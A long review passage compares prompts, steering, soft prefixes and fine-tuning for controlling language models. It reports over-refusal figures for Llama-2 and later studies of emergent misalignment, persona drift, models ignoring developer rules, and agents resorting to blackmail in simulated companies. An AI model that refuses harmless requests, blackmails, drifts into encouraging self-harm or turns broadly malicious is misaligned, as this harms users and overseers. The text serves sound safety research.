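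Prefixes did much better when the network already had the necessary skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small transformer on four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did one more or less at random. A prefix trained for one of the tasks made the model do that task with 90 to 98 per cent accuracy.

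They also taught these four tasks to a transformer with 40 layers and then tested it on two new ones. With a prefix of ten vectors, it sorted the numbers and then added one with 93 per cent accuracy, but it reached only 1 per cent when it had to replace each number with a count of how often that number occurred. Even a transformer with only two layers and two heads can solve the counting task. Training had never combined sorting with adding one, so the "range of tasks" in the Bayesian account has to include combinations of familiar skills.

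### Two examples that no prompt can teach

Some of these failures might be due to too short a prefix, but a longer one doesn't always help. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. Under mild conditions on a one-layer transformer, they constructed two training examples that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce.

Both examples end in the same token but require different outputs there. With a prompt, the attention output at this token is again (1 − α) times the old output plus α times a vector p from the prompt. The query depends only on the shared token, so p is the same in both examples. Only α can differ, and it is always positive.

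As a simplified case, suppose the third number in the attention output is 0 in both examples without a prompt, but has to become 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The third number in p would have to be positive for one example and negative for the other. Adding more vectors to the prompt doesn't resolve this conflict, because it changes p for both examples at once.

Changing the weights avoids the conflict. The old attention outputs differ between the two examples, so fine-tuning can train the MLP to map each one to its own target. When Wang, Chauhan and colleagues tested three such pairs, lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error beyond a certain point. Fine-tuning the MLP and using a rank-2 LoRA each reduced the error almost to zero.

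They left open whether the same construction works in a network with several layers. They also proved that someone can build a transformer that approximates any function from a broad class of smooth ones, given a suitable soft prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) defend a similar claim in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. These results are compatible with the failures because the weights determine what a prompt can do. In the simplest constructions by Petrov and colleagues, the prompt holds a table of answers and the weights only serve to look them up, which is not how ordinary language models work.

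### Is attention the reason prefixes fail?

In a deep network, a prefix at one layer changes the inputs to the next, so it can affect where later layers attend. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the effect is more limited than that of fine-tuning. In their 2023 text, they nevertheless concluded that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn" tasks that need new attention patterns. Genewein and colleagues quote a version with the more cautious wording "may not be able to learn".

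Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute the explanation. They report that prefixes change attention patterns in large language models considerably but still perform badly. They attribute this to a trade-off between the prefix and the input. If every position gets equal weight, a prefix of 32 vectors takes half of the attention when the input has 32 tokens, but only about 1 per cent when it has 3,200. A prefix strong enough to affect a long conversation may therefore leave too little attention for a short question.

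Their method takes the prefix out of this competition. It leaves the ordinary attention output o alone and adds a separate term,

o + φ(q)ᵀM

where q is the query, φ is a simple fixed function and M is a trained matrix. They compared it with other methods on three classification datasets, using only one training example per class. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
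|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, BigBench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GoEmotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, DBpedia | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, BigBench | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

Plain prefixes clearly did worst, but the improvement doesn't show that the trade-off was the cause. The new method removes the competition for attention and also replaces a few vectors with a more flexible matrix, and either change could have helped. M is also effectively a set of weights, and Wang, Chen and colleagues note that with a trainable φ the extra term would amount to a small MLP. The result may therefore be better evidence about the advantages of adding weights than about prefixes.

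It also leaves the failure at counting unexplained. That network had 40 layers, so the prefix could influence attention in almost all of them, but it still learned nothing useful. A prefix may be able to change attention a great deal, but not in the way a particular task requires.

### From toy models to large ones

Coin flips are useful examples because the best possible prediction is known exactly. Nobody can calculate it for a large language model, since nobody knows the full range of tasks in its training data. Genewein and colleagues also warn that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can make a real model fall short of the Bayesian ideal. They expect better models to come closer to it.

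The limit on new tasks probably holds for large models in principle, but it is hard to apply. A large model has learned so many skills that a task that looks new may only combine skills it already has. If a prompt fails, the model may lack the skill, or the prompt may be poor.

The coin mixture is a less reliable guide to large models. A coin predictor can only receive flips, whereas a language model's prompt can state that the coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical predictor that treats its prompt as a program specifying its predictions, which lets it adopt any mixture. They call this construction artificial, but describing the mixture to a language model in words is similar. Their experiments don't address whether the language model would then update its predictions correctly after each flip.

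Soft prompts can produce more distinct outputs than text prompts in a real model, though many of those outputs may be useless. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

### Where context generalizes better

Changing the weights avoids the limits on prompts, but a model can often do more with a fact in its context than with the same fact in its training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the set into its context, then asked questions whose answers followed from those facts. With the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents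 into the context, because longer contexts caused interference.

One dataset paired the names of fictional celebrities with descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington with "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For the celebrities in the test, the name always came before the description. The model then had to pick the right name from four, given only the description. With the dataset in its context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Other celebrities' names sometimes came after the description in the dataset, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names.

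A likely reason is that fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the description after the name, which does little to make the name more likely after the description. With the sentence in its context, the model can look up either part from the other. If the coffee company fine-tunes its assistant on "The M7 takes filter F2", the assistant may not be able to say which machine takes filter F2, but it should be able to if the same sentence is in the system prompt.

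The advantage of context varied with the task:

- **Comparisons between invented things.** The model learned statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Context was better, but by less than with the celebrities.
- **Simple deductions.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave results above chance, and context gave much better ones.
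- **A connected body of knowledge.** This dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Context was better at reversals and deductions. When the training data revealed only a new category's parent, context helped very little with questions about its other properties.

Fine-tuned models got some reversals right in the connected dataset, probably because other facts helped them infer the answer. For example, if a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact can help it link eagles to birds. Fine-tuned models can therefore sometimes reverse a relation, even though they failed to do so for the celebrities.

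Lampinen and colleagues then used context to improve the training data. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence and, with the rest of the dataset in its context, to draw conclusions from each document. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences brought accuracy on the celebrities close to what context achieved, and it often did better than context on the connected dataset. The inferences spell out what the original sentences only imply, without adding outside facts.

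The main results come from one model and mostly from nonsense words, which may put context at a disadvantage. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did much worse with the dataset in its context. The results also differed in a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, where context did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some questions, including deductions. Fine-tuning with added inferences still worked well in that model.

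The amount of data can also reverse which method works better. In a preliminary test, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Putting examples in the context generally worked better when there were only a few, but adding more hardly improved the results, whereas fine-tuning kept improving with more examples.

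## Which controls behaviour more reliably in ordinary use?

A prompt or weight change that can produce a behaviour may do so only some of the time. How often depends on the model, the task and the skill of the person applying the method. This makes results from separate studies hard to compare, so the most useful tests apply several methods to the same task.

### Adding a topic to every reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which Heyman and Vandeputte tried their PSR method, is one such test. It compares prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two instruction-tuned models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its reply. Each model has two lists of 500 concepts.

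For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The fine-tuning methods trained on 72 replies that contained the concept, and most of the steering methods could also use 72 replies without it. A language model then rated each new reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (s_c), followed the instruction (s_i) and was fluent (s_f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

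S = 3 / (1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. A reply that mentions the bridge but doesn't answer the question therefore scores zero.

Prompting had the highest average, 0.894, followed by LoReFT at 0.741, full fine-tuning at 0.676, LoRA at 0.615 and difference-of-means steering at 0.239. LoReFT is run-time conditioning because it trains edits to activations and leaves the weights unchanged, although Wu, Arora and colleagues list it with fine-tuning.

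Most of prompting's average lead over fine-tuning comes from the larger model. On the smaller model, prompting and full fine-tuning scored nearly the same, at 0.71 and 0.68, though the team tried full fine-tuning only on this model and for only 20 concepts. On the larger model, prompting rose to 1.07, while LoRA fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

The conference summary of *AxBench* concludes that well-written prompts give the most reliable steering, but the scores only partly support that wording. They are averages with five test instructions per concept, so they can't show whether one prompt would keep working over hundreds of requests. Comparing prompting and LoRA with sparse autoencoder steering, concept by concept, gives slightly better evidence of reliability. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each of which can serve as a steering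 vector.) Counting ties as half, prompting outperformed this baseline on 91 per cent of concepts in the smaller model and 98 per cent in the larger, while LoRA outperformed it on 84 and 81 per cent.

### Better training for steering

The trained steering methods in *AxBench* learned by making the example replies more probable. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that this objective was holding them back, and designed one that uses pairs of replies to the same instruction. One reply, y_c, contains the concept, and the other, y, doesn't. While the vector is active, training increases

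Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y_c|) log P(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) log P(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The factor β⁺ is at least 1 and grows when the original model finds the reply with the concept much less likely than the other. A second term does the reverse while the program removes the vector's direction from the activations, so one vector learns both to add the concept and to suppress it.

Unlike DPO, this objective doesn't reward staying close to the original model. The original model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so rewarding closeness to that model would work against the goal.

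Wu, Yu and colleagues also used their method, RePS, to train LoRA, so they tested weight changes too. The table combines their results with those from *AxBench*. Where a model was tested on two concept lists, the table gives the average. The Gemma-3 models were tested on 100 concepts and could write longer replies, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
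|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | – | – |
| LoRA, original training | 0.64 | 0.59 | – | – |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | – |
| One steering vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |

On the smallest model, LoRA with the new objective did better than prompting. On the three larger ones, prompting stayed well ahead, and even a single steering vector did better than LoRA, which is surprising because LoRA is more flexible. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search for good settings might improve LoRA's results. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA depends heavily on its settings, so these scores don't show a limit on weight changes in general.

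Nor is the gap between prompting and steering fixed, since the PSR method later scored above prompting on both Gemma-2 models.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar case for sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* relied on automatic descriptions of each feature, which Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge were often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features in Gemma-2-9B with the tags users attach to Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score but not to prompting's. The selection also made the task easier, because concepts without a good feature were not tested.

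### Prompts, activation edits and logit changes

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* compares run-time methods on goals that developers care about more than mentioning a bridge: refusing harmful requests, choosing true answers and avoiding stereotypes. It tests the methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It doesn't include fine-tuned models for comparison, so it can only rank the run-time methods against each other.

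The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B. A language model gave the conversation scores, and the last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | True answers chosen (%) | Stereotype questions right (%) | Conversation score | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
| Safety-minded system prompt | 90.0 | 50.4 | 76.8 | 7.8 | 52.1 |
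| Prompt with goals and examples | 99.0 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 8.9 | 32.8 |
| Steering towards refusal | 75.0 | 45.0 | 80.2 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| Activation edit against bias | 51.0 | 41.9 | 89.3 | 5.1 | 56.5 |
| Logits contrasted between layers (DoLa) | 70.0 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
| Logits contrasted with a bad prompt (ROSE) | 82.5 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 7.2 | 52.4 |

Prompts had the strongest effect on refusals. But the longer prompt nearly halved accuracy on the stereotype questions and lowered the general knowledge score by 23 points, probably because the extra text interfered with the questions. DoLa had little effect, good or bad.

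The paper recommends activation edits for truthfulness and bias, but its own results hardly justify this. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt that invites bad answers, then lowers the logits of tokens that this prompt makes more likely. All four models chose true answers most often with ROSE, but it more than doubled the average reply time on Llama-2-7B, from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds.

Settings for the activation edits transferred badly between models. An edit meant to improve truthfulness made little difference to Mistral-7B. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a version of the edit with adjusted settings cut the conversation score from 9.0 to 1.0. The share of true answers in the multiple-choice test fell only from 41.1 to 40.9 per cent, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the drop in conversation score.

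The measurements also need careful interpretation. One prompting method, SAGE, has the model judge whether a request is safe before answering. With SAGE, Mistral-7B appeared to refuse all of a set of harmless requests, yet its conversation score rose from 8.2 to 9.05, which would be very unlikely if it refused everything. The refusal test looks for phrases typical of refusals, which the safety judgement may well contain.

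*A Systematic Study* also tried eight combinations of a prompt, an activation edit and a logit method on Llama-2-7B. No combination improved safety, truthfulness and bias at the same time.

### Why a literature review ranks the methods differently

Ostermann and colleagues rank the methods in almost the opposite order. They used published results to rate each method on several criteria. A plus means that the literature commonly shows the method meeting the criterion, and a zero means that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task.

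| Method | Reliability according to Ostermann and colleagues | Average score in *AxBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning | + | 0.676 |
| LoRA | + | 0.615 |
| Difference-of-means steering | + | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0 | 0.165 |

The disagreement is partly about what "reliability" means. Ostermann and colleagues use it to mean stability, so they mark prompting down because its results depend on the wording. Suppose three wordings of a prompt score 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, while a steering vector scores 0.24 every time. The vector is more stable, but any of the three prompts would be the better choice. *AxBench* used one prompt per concept and averaged over hundreds of concepts, so its results don't show how much scores vary with wording.

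The two bodies of evidence also come from different tasks. The evidence for fine-tuning includes BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers trained separately for each task, whereas *AxBench* allowed 72 examples per concept. Much of the evidence for steering concerns a few well-studied behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, for which researchers had searched for a good layer and strength. Published successes of this kind show that a method can work, but they are weaker evidence of how well it will work on the next 500 concepts.

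Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive" and warn that methods with the same rating may differ a lot in accuracy. The benchmark seems the better guide to average performance for a developer choosing a method. Neither source is enough to judge stability, so the developer has to test several wordings of the prompt.

### When instructions conflict

A prompt can fail when someone else gives the model a conflicting instruction, even if the prompt is well worded and the user isn't hostile. For example, the coffee company might tell its assistant to keep replies under 50 words, and a customer might ask for a detailed guide of at least 300. In such cases, companies that offer language models usually intend the model to follow the developer's instruction, which here is the coffee company's.

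Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models follow the system prompt when the user's message contradicts it. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped the two, which gave 1,200 test cases. A program could check every rule, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

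| Model | Follows a single rule (%) | Follows the system prompt's rule in a conflict (%) | Same, with "You must always follow this constraint" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

All six models followed the rules well when each was given alone, so the failures come from conflicts between rules. Stating which rule had priority helped, but not enough. The models also followed some rules more often than others regardless of who gave them, so a test with a single pair of rules could make a system prompt look much stronger or weaker than it is.

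The models rarely mentioned the contradiction. Llama-70B mentioned it most often, in 20 per cent of replies, but in those replies it still followed the user's rule more often than the developer's. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12 per cent of replies, and in those it almost never followed the user's rule but followed neither rule about half the time.

These models are old, and the percentages may not describe current assistants. The test also doesn't measure whether the user's request was unreasonable. If a customer asks for a longer explanation, a company may be happy to let the assistant exceed its length limit, and a sensible system prompt would include that exception.

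Even when rules don't conflict, a model is also less likely to follow all of them as their number grows. If a model follows each rule 90.8 per cent of the time, as GPT-4o did with single rules, and its failures are independent, it will follow five rules at once in 62 per cent of replies and ten in 38 per cent. Real failures are probably not independent, since some requests make several rules harder to follow. But a company that tests each line of its system prompt separately will overestimate how often the assistant follows all of them. The same arithmetic applies to rules learned through fine-tuning.

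### Drift in long conversations

Trained behaviour can also break down during a conversation. Post-training gives a chat model a default character, usually a helpful assistant, that it should keep even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how stable this character is in the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To measure it, they wrote prompts for 275 roles, from reviewer and tutor to ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts per role, giving 1,200 replies for each role. After discarding replies that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations of the rest to get one vector per role. They then averaged the activations of the model in its normal character and subtracted the mean of the role vectors. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

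This direction closely matches the main way the roles differ. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts lie near the other. Gemma's base model, which had no post-training, organizes the roles in nearly the same way. Post-training seems mostly to move the model to one end of an axis that pretraining had already created.

Researchers can then track a model's position on the axis through a conversation. The models stayed near the assistant's end during coding and practical how-to questions. They drifted away when users showed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on how it works. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Long coding conversations remained stable, so length alone doesn't explain the drift.

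To counter it, Lu and colleagues limit how far the activations may move along the axis, which they call activation capping. In its simplest form this amounts to

h′ = h + max(τ − v · h, 0) v

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position that still counts as normal. If τ is 2 and an activation's position is 0.5, the program adds 1.5v. If the position is 3, it adds nothing. Ordinary steering would push in both cases, including on replies that need no correction.

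The Decoder, in *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of...*, reports that capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering benchmark scores. This is a relative reduction, so a rate of 10 per cent would fall to about 4. Lu and colleagues tested capping on drifting conversations and on prompts that use a persona to get around safeguards, but the reported figure doesn't separate the two. In the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model stayed in its normal character and pointed to crisis resources.

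The drift matters more than the remedy when comparing run-time methods with weight changes. The wanted behaviour was already in the weights, but the context undermined it, and a run-time intervention restored much of it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model to its character only loosely. A fine-tuned assistant therefore still needs testing in long conversations.

### One behaviour, by training and by prompt

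Developers use both training and system prompts to make models refuse harmful requests. *A Systematic Study* allows a rough comparison of the two, because its four models had different post-training and received the same safety system prompt. Each table cell shows the result without the prompt and then with it.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
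| Mistral-7B | 67.5 → 90.0 | 9 → 23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.5 → 100 | 40 → 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 → 97.5 | 5 → 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 → 97.5 | 0 → 3 |

Without any prompt, Llama-2-7B refused more harmful requests than Mistral-7B did with one, which suggests that training alone can produce very consistent refusals. But it also refused 40 per cent of the harmless requests, and adding the prompt made it nearly useless on them. The test's harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so models would refuse fewer harmless requests in ordinary use. With the prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 model refused nearly as many harmful requests as Llama-2 and almost never refused a harmless one. Training and prompting together gave the best results here, though the models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

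Wu, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of keeping a topic *out* of replies, which is closer to the coffee company's rule about rivals. They rewrote ordinary requests so that they called for the topic, then used either a system prompt that forbade it or the RePS vector with its sign reversed. A constant vector at every token is equivalent to a changed bias, so this is also a test of one very small weight change. They scored replies as before, but with the rating for the concept turned around. Prompting won on every model, by 1.44 to 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B and by 1.26 to 1.03 on Gemma-3-27B. Neither score is close to 2, the maximum. (The order changes when users deliberately try to override the prompt.)

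Prohibitions also fell short in Anthropic's June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which language models acted as agents in simulated companies and some resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail. Explicit instructions against such acts made them less frequent but did not end them. Occasional failures may be tolerable for a rule about competitors' grinders, but they aren't for blackmail, so a prompt alone is too weak a safeguard against it.

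### What training contributes to prompts

Prompting does well in these comparisons largely because of earlier weight changes. In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) explains that prompting became the standard way to control language models because developers train them so heavily to follow instructions. Prompting did much worse in the reading-level test by An and colleagues, whose model lacked this training.

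For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen say that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair". A steering vector or a LoRA in *AxBench* has to learn each concept from a few dozen examples, whereas a prompt draws on a general skill that the model's developer built with far more data. The benchmark is therefore misleading as a comparison of run-time methods and weight changes, because the winner, prompting, depends on both. But the coffee company gets the instruction-tuned model in any case, so the comparison is fair for its purposes, and it makes sense to try a prompt first.

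A model can be good at following instructions but bad at choosing which to follow when they conflict. Llama-70B followed single rules 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent for Llama-8B, yet it obeyed the system prompt in only 14.2 per cent of replies when instructions conflicted. Developers can separately train a model on which instruction takes priority, using examples in which the two disagree. Geng and colleagues tried fine-tuning and found only modest improvements.

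## What else changes when one behaviour is changed?

An intervention that reliably produces the wanted behaviour can also change other behaviour. In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

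### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The training data were about 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. Users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control caused broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The second is more informative, because the model learned to write the same insecure code and only the apparent reason differed.

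The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Other kinds of bad training data can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned, even though a reward carries much less information than a written answer.

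Open models are less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 of them twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, they counted only the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code versions. Three models became significantly more misaligned once, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so both times. Those two were the only instruction-tuned models with more than 200 billion parameters. This size threshold may apply only to insecure code, since in earlier work cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, medical data made a 32-billion-parameter model misaligned about 42 per cent of the time.

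The misbehaviour usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions became significantly worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. This is a little too optimistic, because a test that finds no significant difference can miss a small one, and under adversarial prompts the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

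### Why it spreads

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens one of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder:

1. They recorded how strongly each of its 2.1 million features was active before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and steered the model with each one.
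3. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The most effective feature represents a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents and linked the features to stories about villains and domination.

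*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the model before fine-tuning and removed them from the activations throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the same directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. Removing the directions from the weight updates instead of the activations had almost no effect, which suggests that the weights can produce the same activations in another way.

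This explanation fits the control experiment with legitimate requests, because an assistant that helps a teacher need not be malicious. It fits less well with a result in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this also made it somewhat misaligned. They speculate that the model still associates such answers with malice.

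### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Adding harmless data can suppress misalignment but may not remove all of it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues show that misbehaviour can remain in situations that resemble the training data.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25 per cent. With the same prompt, it was still 22.3 per cent when insecure code made up a fifth of the data.

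Topics other than programming can also trigger misaligned answers. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Training on harmless conversations *after* the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 of them, the misalignment rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41 per cent, which was still higher than the rate without that prompt.

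Suppose the coffee company fine-tunes its assistant on old support chats, some of which contain careless advice about descaling. General safety questions may not reveal any resulting problems, so the company should also test the assistant on descaling and other topics from those chats.

### The same effect from a prompt

Examples in a prompt can also cause broad misbehaviour without any change to the weights. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Afonin and colleagues reported in late 2025 that rates of misbehaviour were 2 to 17 per cent with examples of bad medical and security advice, but zero with examples of insecure code.

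In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading bad advice is enough to change a model's other behaviour. They put eight pieces of bad advice about money or extreme sports into the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in one version as sample replies by an assistant and in the other as extracts from documents. The model then answered 64 other questions.

The rate of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher with the sample replies than with the documents for money, and 31.6 points higher for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1 per cent. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money or danger. With an instruction to continue the style of the financial documents, the rate for those documents rose from zero to 68 per cent.

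This result is expected if a prompt serves as evidence about the current task, because sample replies are evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, while a document is mainly evidence about what somebody wrote. But several other leading and open-weight models showed no gap, so the result doesn't hold for language models in general.

### A thousand small edits

Direct weight edits change only a few matrices, but their side effects accumulate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general language ability stayed stable for about ten rounds, then declined rapidly and had almost completely collapsed by the last round.

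To explain this, Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part takes the component of the input along v_i, multiplies it by σ_i and writes the result along u_i. A few parts with large σ_i account for much of the model's performance. When the matrices kept only the largest parts, whose σ_i made up 5 per cent of the total, the model recovered about 63 per cent of its original performance. Random changes to these parts also did more damage than equally large changes elsewhere. As the edits accumulated, the directions of these parts rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

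Their remedy, called REVIVE, removes any part of an edit that reads from or writes to the main directions. For example, suppose W is diag(10, 1) and an edit would add

ΔW = [0.5 0.2; 0.3 0.4]

If the first direction is protected, only the 0.4 remains. REVIVE kept models usable through up to 20,000 edits. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, MEMIT with REVIVE still had a success rate of 83 per cent on one of the two test sets.

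A model can also fail while the usual editing tests look normal. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with several methods and then tested the model on facts that no edit had touched. The last column is for questions the model answered using three retrieved documents: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading.

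| Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits | General knowledge (%) | Perplexity | Right answers with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.8 | 9.8 | 59.2 |
| LoRA with cautious settings | 62.8 | 29.0 | 47.1 |
| MEMIT | 60.5 | 11.5 | 45.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5 | 30.7 | 2.9 |

The cautious LoRA left general knowledge unchanged but tripled the perplexity. The model had also become worse at judging documents. Anand measured this with

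M = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

where q is a question, c a document, y_mem the answer the model remembers and y_alt a competing answer. A discerning model should have a high M for some documents and a low M for others. After the LoRA edits, the spread of this measure across facts, oriented towards the answer in the document, fell by 36 per cent when the documents made false claims. A random weight change of matching size reduced it by only 2 per cent.

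After editing, three of the five combinations of model and method did no better than guessing on general knowledge, although tests of the edits themselves showed complete success. However, Anand estimated the matrix C, which protects existing associations in MEMIT and AlphaEdit, from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000. This may have made both methods look worse.

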